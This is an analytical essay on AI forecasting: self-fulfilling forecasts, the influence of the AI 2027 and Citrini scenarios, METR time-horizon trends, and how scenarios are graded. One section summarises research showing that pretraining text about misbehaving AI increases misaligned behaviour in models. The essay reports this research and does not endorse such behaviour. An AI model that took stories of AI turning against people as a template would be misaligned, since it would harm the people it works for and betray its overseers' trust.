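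Perdomo later showed that forecasters can get around even this by choosing at random between forecasts. In the ban example, they could publish 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. The event would then happen about half the time, matching the average forecast, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone predict when it would happen. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass this kind of test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

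### Why scenarios are harder

To calculate a self-consistent forecast, the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct public forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction can also be impossible, even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

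The reaction to a prediction also has to stay the same over time. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption is doubtful for AI scenarios, because the first vivid story about superintelligence may alarm officials who would ignore the fifth.

The existence proof covers a list of numbers as well as a single number, but a scenario also contains characters, decisions and political events. An investor may remember the revenue figures in AI 2027, while a security official remembers the theft of the model. If investors respond by speeding up AI development and governments respond by slowing it down, the expected date may hardly change even though the scenario has affected both groups.

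*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not guarantee that they publish the self-consistent number either. In the mild example, suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with an incident counting as 1 and no incident as 0. The average penalty is 0.2400 for publishing 40% but 0.2388 for publishing 42.5%, because the higher forecast makes incidents rarer and so easier to predict. That difference is tiny, but a forecaster who mainly wants to prevent incidents has a much stronger reason to exaggerate, since publishing 100% would cut the chance of an incident to 10%, at least until people stopped believing the forecasts.

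### AI 2027 in Washington

Kokotajlo and colleagues said that their goal in AI 2027 was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. If that conversation had led governments to slow AI down, the scenario would have become less accurate.

The scenario reached at least one powerful reader, US Vice President JD Vance. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, count Vance among the millions who read it, and Marcus writes that Vance mentioned it by name. Vance's actual reference was less direct. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he mentioned reading the paper by one of Douthat's podcast guests, apparently Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control,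 Vance was unsure, because China might not pause as well. The interview is good evidence that Vance knew of the scenario, but it does not show that reading it changed any policy.

Marcus goes further, arguing that the scenario's talking points caught on in Washington and that such stories are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they help the companies raise money and race ahead. This is plausible, since an official who reads that China is only months behind may decide to hurry, even if the story ends with AI killing almost everyone.

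But Marcus does not measure the effect, and other causes already existed. Before AI 2027 came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so investors and officials could have heard that it was close without the scenario. Better evidence would be internal documents that cite AI 2027 as a reason for a decision, or officials who changed course after reading it when similar officials who hadn't read it did not. Marcus also called the scenario a fantasy after Kokotajlo had moved the expected date later. Forecast dates have since moved earlier. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That weakens the charge that the urgency had no basis.

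### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Share prices react within hours, so a scenario's effect should be easier to detect in the stock market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. In the scenario, AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers by 2028, and consumer spending has collapsed.

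On the Monday, the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the scenario the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the week's dip "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

There were other possible causes. TheStreet Pro (2026) reports that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, although its own columnist thought fear of AI did more damage. Investors were also already nervous. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay that warned office workers about AI and drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

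Citrini's scenario probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how many of the 800 points it caused. One check would be to compare the companies that would lose most in the scenario with those mainly vulnerable to tariffs. If the first group fell much further, with no other news about it, the case for Citrini's influence would be stronger.

The scenario was about unemployment and spending in 2028, so a fall in share prices did not make it come true. Frightened investors might push companies to replace staff sooner, which would make the crisis more likely, while a frightened government might prepare for it. Some readers disagreed with the scenario. Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities argued in a published rebuttal that the real crisis was ignorance of basic economics, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

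Citrini had clearly stated that its scenario was not a prediction, according to DePorre, but this did not prevent the alarm. Authors who expect a disclaimer to control how people use their scenario are probably too optimistic.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include stories about AI turning against people. A published scenario could join that text and affect how the systems it describes behave, even if it persuades no human reader.

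In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about how AI behaves changes the behaviour of models trained on it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made misaligned behaviour more common in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

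This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything available for Washington or the stock market, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers added many documents, whereas one published scenario is a tiny part of a large model's training text. The experiment therefore does not show that AI 2027 made any AI system behave worse. It does suggest that developers should pay attention to how much such text they train on, and that stories in which AI behaves well could be useful training material.

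### A scenario meant to come true

In July 2026 the team behind AI 2027 published a scenario with the opposite purpose. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it thinks the scenario is plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that careful interventions could spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

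The authors gave themselves one large advantage. American leaders in the story are wise because the authors decided they would be, while everyone else behaves believably and tries to thwart America when that would pay, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. The plan therefore has to work even if China is looking for ways to cheat:

1. The US and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
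2. The chips go into data centres that each country lets the other inspect.
3. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
4. AI systems at that level help to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

By the scenario's calculations, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the official project has to finish before then. The scenario presents China's agreement as plausible because China shares some of America's fears and would gain from an enforced tie in a race it is losing.

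According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. The low chance of adoption is a weak objection to the plan, because the plan is supposed to raise that chance. It matters more whether the plan's most important assumption, that American leaders are wise, is realistic. By assuming this, the story skips the plan's hardest task, which is persuading them. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that the plan takes for granted that American leaders will see AI as a race with China by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. Another, in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040* thread, doubted that material this strange would persuade policymakers.

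Publishing the estimate of 5–20% could itself affect the outcome. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Governments considering a treaty are probably closer to trackers, because each would prepare seriously only if it expected the other to do so. Suppose a deal has a 5% chance when the published forecast is below 30%, and a 60% chance when the forecast is 30% or more. Then a forecast of either 5% or 60% would be correct once published, and the forecaster's choice between them helps determine the deal's chance. But publishing 60% would raise that chance only if both governments believed the forecast, and they have little reason to believe one from people campaigning for the deal.

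Plan A does not need to persuade everyone now. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This suggests that it is fairer to judge Plan A by whether officials use it after a crisis than by whether the whole story comes true. Kokotajlo also wants smaller steps, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on how much computing power companies use for research. If a government adopted these after a crisis and its officials had worked from the plan, Plan A would have had an effect even without a treaty.

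### Judging a warning that people heeded

A scenario should state whether it assumes that nobody reacts to it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does this by putting its condition, that nobody slows AI development, next to its dates. If governments slowed development by adopting Plan A and the dates passed without the predicted systems, the forecasts would not have been wrong, because their condition would not have been met.

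Where authors can estimate how people will react to a forecast, they should give the probability both without and with that reaction. For the AI incident, these would be 60% and 40%. The 62% estimate for automated AI research is easier for the inspectorate's team to handle, because a report from a mid-sized country with no leading AI company will hardly change American laboratories' plans. The team should still consider reactions at home, where companies might move their research abroad to avoid inspection.

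When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, an observer has to ask whether anyone acted on the warning, because the outcome is weaker evidence against a warning that people heeded. Suppose an observer initially thinks the warning is equally likely to be sound, with a 60% risk of disaster if nobody acts, or exaggerated, with a 10% risk. If nobody acts and the disaster doesn't happen, the chance that the warning was sound falls from 50% to 31%. If people act and halve the risk in either case, it falls only to 42%.

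Forecasters could abuse this by claiming that people heeded every warning that did not come true. To prevent that, they should write down in advance who would have to act, what they would have to do and how much it would lower the risk. If the disaster does not happen and none of those people acted, the forecasters cannot take credit for preventing it.

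## Setting scenarios against trend forecasts

Judging whether readers' reactions to a scenario changed anything requires an estimate of what would have happened without them, and observers usually use a trend forecast. The forecaster must decide what to measure, which curve to fit, how far to extend it and how wide a range to put around the result. AI forecasters most often start from METR's time horizon. With that measure, the choice of curve can change a forecast from under three weeks of human work to ten years of it.

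Moore's law is the strongest example in favor of trend forecasting. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling about every year and expected this to continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than 50 years. But in 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over a decade, doubling every year produces a thousandfold increase, while doubling every two years produces a 32-fold one, so a forecaster can be right about the shape of a trend and still be badly wrong about where it leads.

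### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *T*. The curve can be written as

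P(*T*) = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the time horizon at 50% success, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, and a smaller *b* widens the gap. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum writer tdo (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.8.

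A time horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

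### The doubling time depends on the period

METR finds the trend by fitting a line to the logarithm of models' time horizons, using only the models that beat every earlier one (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole but has been closer to four since 2024. The values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) show the change clearly.

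| Period | Time horizon at 50% success | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 to December 2024 (GPT-4 to o1) | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 10-fold | 6.3 months |
| December 2024 to February 2026 (o1 to Claude Opus 4.6) | 40 minutes to 12 hours | 18-fold | 3.4 months |
| The whole period | 4 minutes to 12 hours | 180-fold | 4.7 months |

These are crude estimates from two end points each, and the last point is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.7 months at the low end of that interval and 2.1 months at the high end. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few failures to show the limit of its ability. The long tasks are also the least well measured, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

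The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the trend line without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR's human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

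The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The progress from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within this easier range, yet horizons grew more slowly then than in the later period, so the later acceleration may be even larger than the doubling times suggest.

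Changing the assumed doubling time by a month or two has large effects. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). This helped bring forward their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about a year and a half.

### From 12 hours to the end of 2027

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wants to predict the time horizon in December 2027, 22 months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double 5.5 times by then and be about 45 times as long. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.1 times and be about 9 times as long.

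| Time horizon in February 2026 | In December 2027, doubling every seven months | In December 2027, doubling every four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 hours (low end of METR's interval) | 47 hours | 240 hours |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 106 hours | 543 hours |
| 66 hours (high end) | 583 hours | 2,987 hours |

The middle row ranges from under three weeks of full-time work to more than three months. The uncertain starting point matters even more than the growth rate here, because the high end of METR's interval is about 12 times the low end, while the faster rate gives a result only about 5 times that of the slower one. After about 34 months, the growth rate would matter more.

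METR's next record did not show whether the faster or slower growth rate was right. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that METR estimated about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Two or three months of growth from 12 hours would give 17 to 20 hours at the faster rate and 15 to 16 at the slower, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

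METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where a task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A forecaster now has to decide which kind of task the curve should represent.

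The range around a forecast should cover uncertainty about the growth rate as well as the starting value. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January, when the record time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Ten more months of growth from there would lead to 32 hours at the slower rate and 68 at the faster, both above the January median.

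### Curves that steepen

All these calculations assume a steady doubling time, but a strong enough feedback loop would shorten each doubling. Every row of the next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026, and the first doubling takes four months.

| How long each later doubling takes | Time horizon in December 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| As long as the one before | 540 hours |
| 10% less than the one before | 2,300 hours |
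| 15% less | 20,000 hours, or about ten working years |
| 20% less | No finite value: the curve reaches infinity in October 2027 |

After two doublings, the curve in the last row is only about three and a half weeks ahead of the steady one, and companies don't release record-breaking models often enough for anyone to notice a gap that small. For now, a forecaster who picks the steeper curve is relying mostly on a theory about what AI will do to research rather than on measurements.

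METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but those data end before most of the recent acceleration. Single measurements can also mislead. In 2025, one reader of tdko's thread took GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success as strong evidence against AI 2027's steepening curve, which was at four hours for the end of that year. A model reached four hours in early 2026.

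Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores raises the same problem. According to Naam, the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points in the index, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. METR estimates that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If the earlier pace matched a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown 3.3-fold a year before the change and 9.6-fold a year after it, though METR's interval allows 6-fold to 28-fold for the later rate.

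A trend forecast also depends on which models it includes. Using only Anthropic's public models, a forecaster could draw a trend line that jumps once at Mythos and has the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so the shape of the curve depends partly on the measure. One example is METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people improve a piece of work more cheaply than AI does. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, the two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces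 a new metric*. A forecaster starting from that measure in mid-2026 would have been much less impressed than one starting from 16 hours.

### What each method needs, states and hides

| | Trend forecast | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs | Several years of comparable measurements | Drivers, and authors who can imagine how people will respond to them |
| States | A number and a date that anyone can check | Causes, decisions and the order of events |
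| Hides | Why the line rises, and what would stop it | How likely the story is, and whatever its authors overlooked |
| Works best | While the causes stay the same | When policy, conflict or a new method could break the trend |

Nobody could have predicted the American export order of June 2026 from a benchmark curve. A scenario team could have written about such an order at length without knowing how capable the restricted models would be.

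The missing causes matter because two explanations of the same trend can lead to opposite forecasts. In November 2026 METR rearranged OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and found that progress had sped up around March. The forum writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should drop once the company has caught up. If a feedback loop caused the speedup instead, the pace would hold or rise. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

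Trend forecasts can also influence the trends they predict. According to The Indian Express, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing METR's curve. The curve may be rising partly because investors expect it to, so it might not continue if they change their minds.

### Do the trends describe real work?

Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do inside an AI company. Agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

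Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had earlier complained that METR's tasks are unrealistic, quoting METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a computer can mark every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

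METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. It also says that its human completion times apply to a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and by Naam's account METR understood that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That could reduce the unexplained gap to three- or fourfold. If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast. Even the full 33-fold difference is five doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

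Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap at OpenAI is widening at 80% success. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check, because it gives success rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows below come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
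| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark pace, while the horizon at 80% barely moved. The 80% figures are especially rough because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, but they support Naam's claim about slow growth at that level. The two horizons have grown at very similar rates on METR's benchmark, so real work seems to differ from the benchmark in some way.

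One likely reason is that task length no longer predicts an agent's success as well. In the fitted curves, *b* falls from about 1 in March to 0.7 in October. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent that often completes six-hour tasks but still fails some ten-minute ones will have a fairly long 50% horizon and a short 80% horizon.

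The best reply to Naam is that company data don't hold the tasks fixed. OpenAI's researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate for two-hour tasks can stay flat even as AI gets better. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. But company figures can also overstate AI's abilities. In the earlier data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

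AI can also speed up research without finishing tasks alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-times speed-up. This is a real gain on research work, but the pilot covered only one task, with a result that a computer can measure.

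Naam is right about the level, because a benchmark horizon doesn't measure the length of real work that AI can do unsupervised. The case for slow growth is much weaker, since it holds at an 80% success rate but apparently not at 50%. Which rate to use depends on the decision. A company whose researchers check everything can profit from an agent that fails half the time, but a company that wants to do without researchers needs a success rate of at least 80%, and probably higher.

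### Using a trend inside a scenario

Several projects already combine the two methods. In an annex to the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues draw all four scenarios as curves of the 80% time horizon for software tasks. Readers can compare each new measurement with the curves, which is much harder with a description in words.

In the "progress continues" scenario, AI can do many professional tasks in 2030 that take people a month. If that means tasks of 167 working hours at 80% success, the length of task AI can do has to double 5.4 times from the four hours it reached in early 2026. If it doubles every seven months, as in the older trend, AI gets there in 2029, which fits the scenario well. If it doubles every four months, as in the newer trend, AI gets there around the beginning of 2028, about two years earlier than in the scenario. The scenario's name therefore suits the older trend.

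AI 2027 also starts from trends, but critics can see where and why it departs from them, which isn't true of most scenarios. The British Government Office for Science warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark. The difference between METR's time horizon and its expenditure horizon supports this advice.

A team that wants to combine the methods could work like this:

1. Choose two or three measures that bear on the decision, including at least one from real work.
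2. Fit each trend over more than one period and extend it. This is the default, with a range wide enough to cover both the different rates and the doubtful starting value.
3. For each scenario, write down which trend bends, when and why.
4. Calculate what each measure should show on a fixed date in each scenario.
5. If two scenarios give nearly the same figure, find another sign that separates them.

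When a scenario starts from the trend, its authors have to justify every departure from it. The trend still isn't neutral, because steady trends in AI have so far depended on rapid growth in computing power. A team that expects this growth to end should present that as a departure from the trend and justify it like any other.

The inspectorate's team has already moved its signpost to late 2027, so it needs figures for that December. It starts from the rough 50% horizon for OpenAI's research tasks, which was 2.2 hours in October 2026. The bends in the table are invented.

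| Scenario | Which trend bends, when and why | Time horizon in December 2027 | Growth since October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | None; the horizon keeps doubling every five months | 15 hours | 7-fold |
| Strengthening loop | The doubling time halves in April 2027, as AI begins to choose good experiments | 46 hours | 21-fold |
| Limits of judgement | The doubling time triples in April 2027, as the remaining tasks need judgement that AI lacks | 7 hours | 3.3-fold |
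| Strict government limits | Growth stops in July 2027, when a cap on training takes effect | 8 hours | 3.5-fold |

The team should compare the growth figures in the last column, because a constant error in the measured hours cancels out of them. A 21-fold rise would be a strong reason to hire inspectors quickly. A rise of about 3.4-fold would be consistent with two scenarios that call for different decisions. The team could check the law for a cap, since a cap would be public. If there were one, the team might expect research to speed up again if it were lifted. If there were no cap, the team should look at success rates for choosing and designing experiments. If those had stayed low while agents got better at running the experiments, the small staff the team plans to hire in 2027 would probably be enough for a while.

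## Judging scenarios by accuracy and by their effect on decisions

The inspectorate's team cannot check its four figures until December 2027, but some published scenarios describe years that have already arrived, and people have begun to grade them. When a scenario includes numbers, grading is mostly arithmetic, though the grader still has to choose what to count and how to average it. Finding out whether a scenario led anyone to a better decision is much harder.

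### What can be scored

A forecaster who gives probabilities can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened. For *N* yes-or-no questions, let *p*ᵢ be the probability given to event *i*, and let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it does, an author who gave 65% will score 0.12 and one who gave 35% will score 0.42. If it doesn't, those scores will be reversed.

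Under this rule, exaggerating worsens an author's expected score. An author who believes 65% can expect a score of 0.23 from publishing 65%, and a worse score of 0.29 from publishing 90%. But scores on a few questions are weak evidence of skill. Suppose each event really has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.01 per question, so it would take about 340 independent questions to distinguish it clearly from luck.

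Forecasters can also score a range of dates. For a range meant to contain the answer 80% of the time, a common rule adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalizes wide ranges as well as misses. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070, about 43 years. Kokotajlo would get the better score even if the milestone came in 2033, three years after his range ends.

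Dated claims in a story usually come without probabilities, so graders measure how fast real events move relative to the story. If a company in the story reaches a revenue figure after six months and the real company takes nine, reality is moving at 67% of the story's pace.

A set of scenarios without probabilities is the hardest to grade, because a grader can check only whether the actual outcome fell within the set and how much the set ruled out. Nearly anything that happens by 2030 will match one of the OECD's four scenarios, which range from a stall to an acceleration, so a match will deserve little credit.

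### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

The most detailed grading of an AI scenario is by two of its own authors. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later estimated about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

| Measure | How reality compared with AI 2027 |
| --- | --- |
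| Leading company's annualised revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model, among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
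| Leading company's valuation | Behind: $500 billion in October 2025, against June in the story |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | Far behind: 74.5% by mid-2025, against 85% predicted from a start of 72% |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted pace |

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains that the difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the 65% figure because they are much less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That is sensible, and choosing the less flattering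 average counts in their favour.

The 17% figure caused a small dispute. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the speed-up of research was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% figure obscured how far behind it was. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, so the whole line had shifted down while its slope had hardly changed. Suppose, for example, that a story starts with a speed-up of 1.2 and predicts 1.5 a year later, and its authors then decide that the true values were 1.0 and 1.25. The speed-up grew by 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted growth. Measured from the original 1.2, however, it grew by only 0.05, which is 17%. Both figures are correct, so a grader should publish the starting value along with the pace. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the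 authors were comparing two of their own estimates.

In August 2026 the team regraded the story and got 70–90%. It dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the largest remaining numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in a survey of public opinion. The story's account of mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority, also appears to have been wrong.

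Descriptions in words are easier to grade generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, including the prediction that coding agents would become useful while personal assistants struggled to find users. They had expected the leading company's rivals to be three to nine months behind, but the gap among American companies was more like zero to two months. A passage about how companies train their models should get no credit as a forecast because, as they admitted, it was already true when they published it.

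Anyone grading a scenario has to decide which claims matter. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely answer on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement. Errors in smaller details are weak evidence against the forecast, and correct details may be luck.

Outsiders' checks have been less thorough. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged in autumn 2025 that reality was about one month behind the scenario, which would mean events had moved at roughly 83% of the scenario's pace in the six months since it was published. Ramez Naam compared the scenario with real work inside OpenAI and reached a much less favourable result.

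### Using the pace to move the dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grading of AI 2027 as a forecasting method. They write down a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are following it, and then adjust the remaining dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 put in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

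This assumes that the scenario has the right shape and is wrong only about speed. By November there was reason to doubt that. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's measurements at Anthropic were correct, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the closely related speed-up of software research had been the measure furthest behind. The average pace during the slow early part of a scenario is therefore a poor guide to the pace later, when a feedback loop takes over.

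The team's own dates moved a good deal over the same period.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
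| April 2026 | AGI | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Every row except the last shows medians. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so dates are comparable only within one milestone. The AGI dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the April 2026 dates include the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

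Several newspapers wrote in early 2026 that the team had delayed its forecast, but they compared the team's earlier most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and it then moved earlier again.

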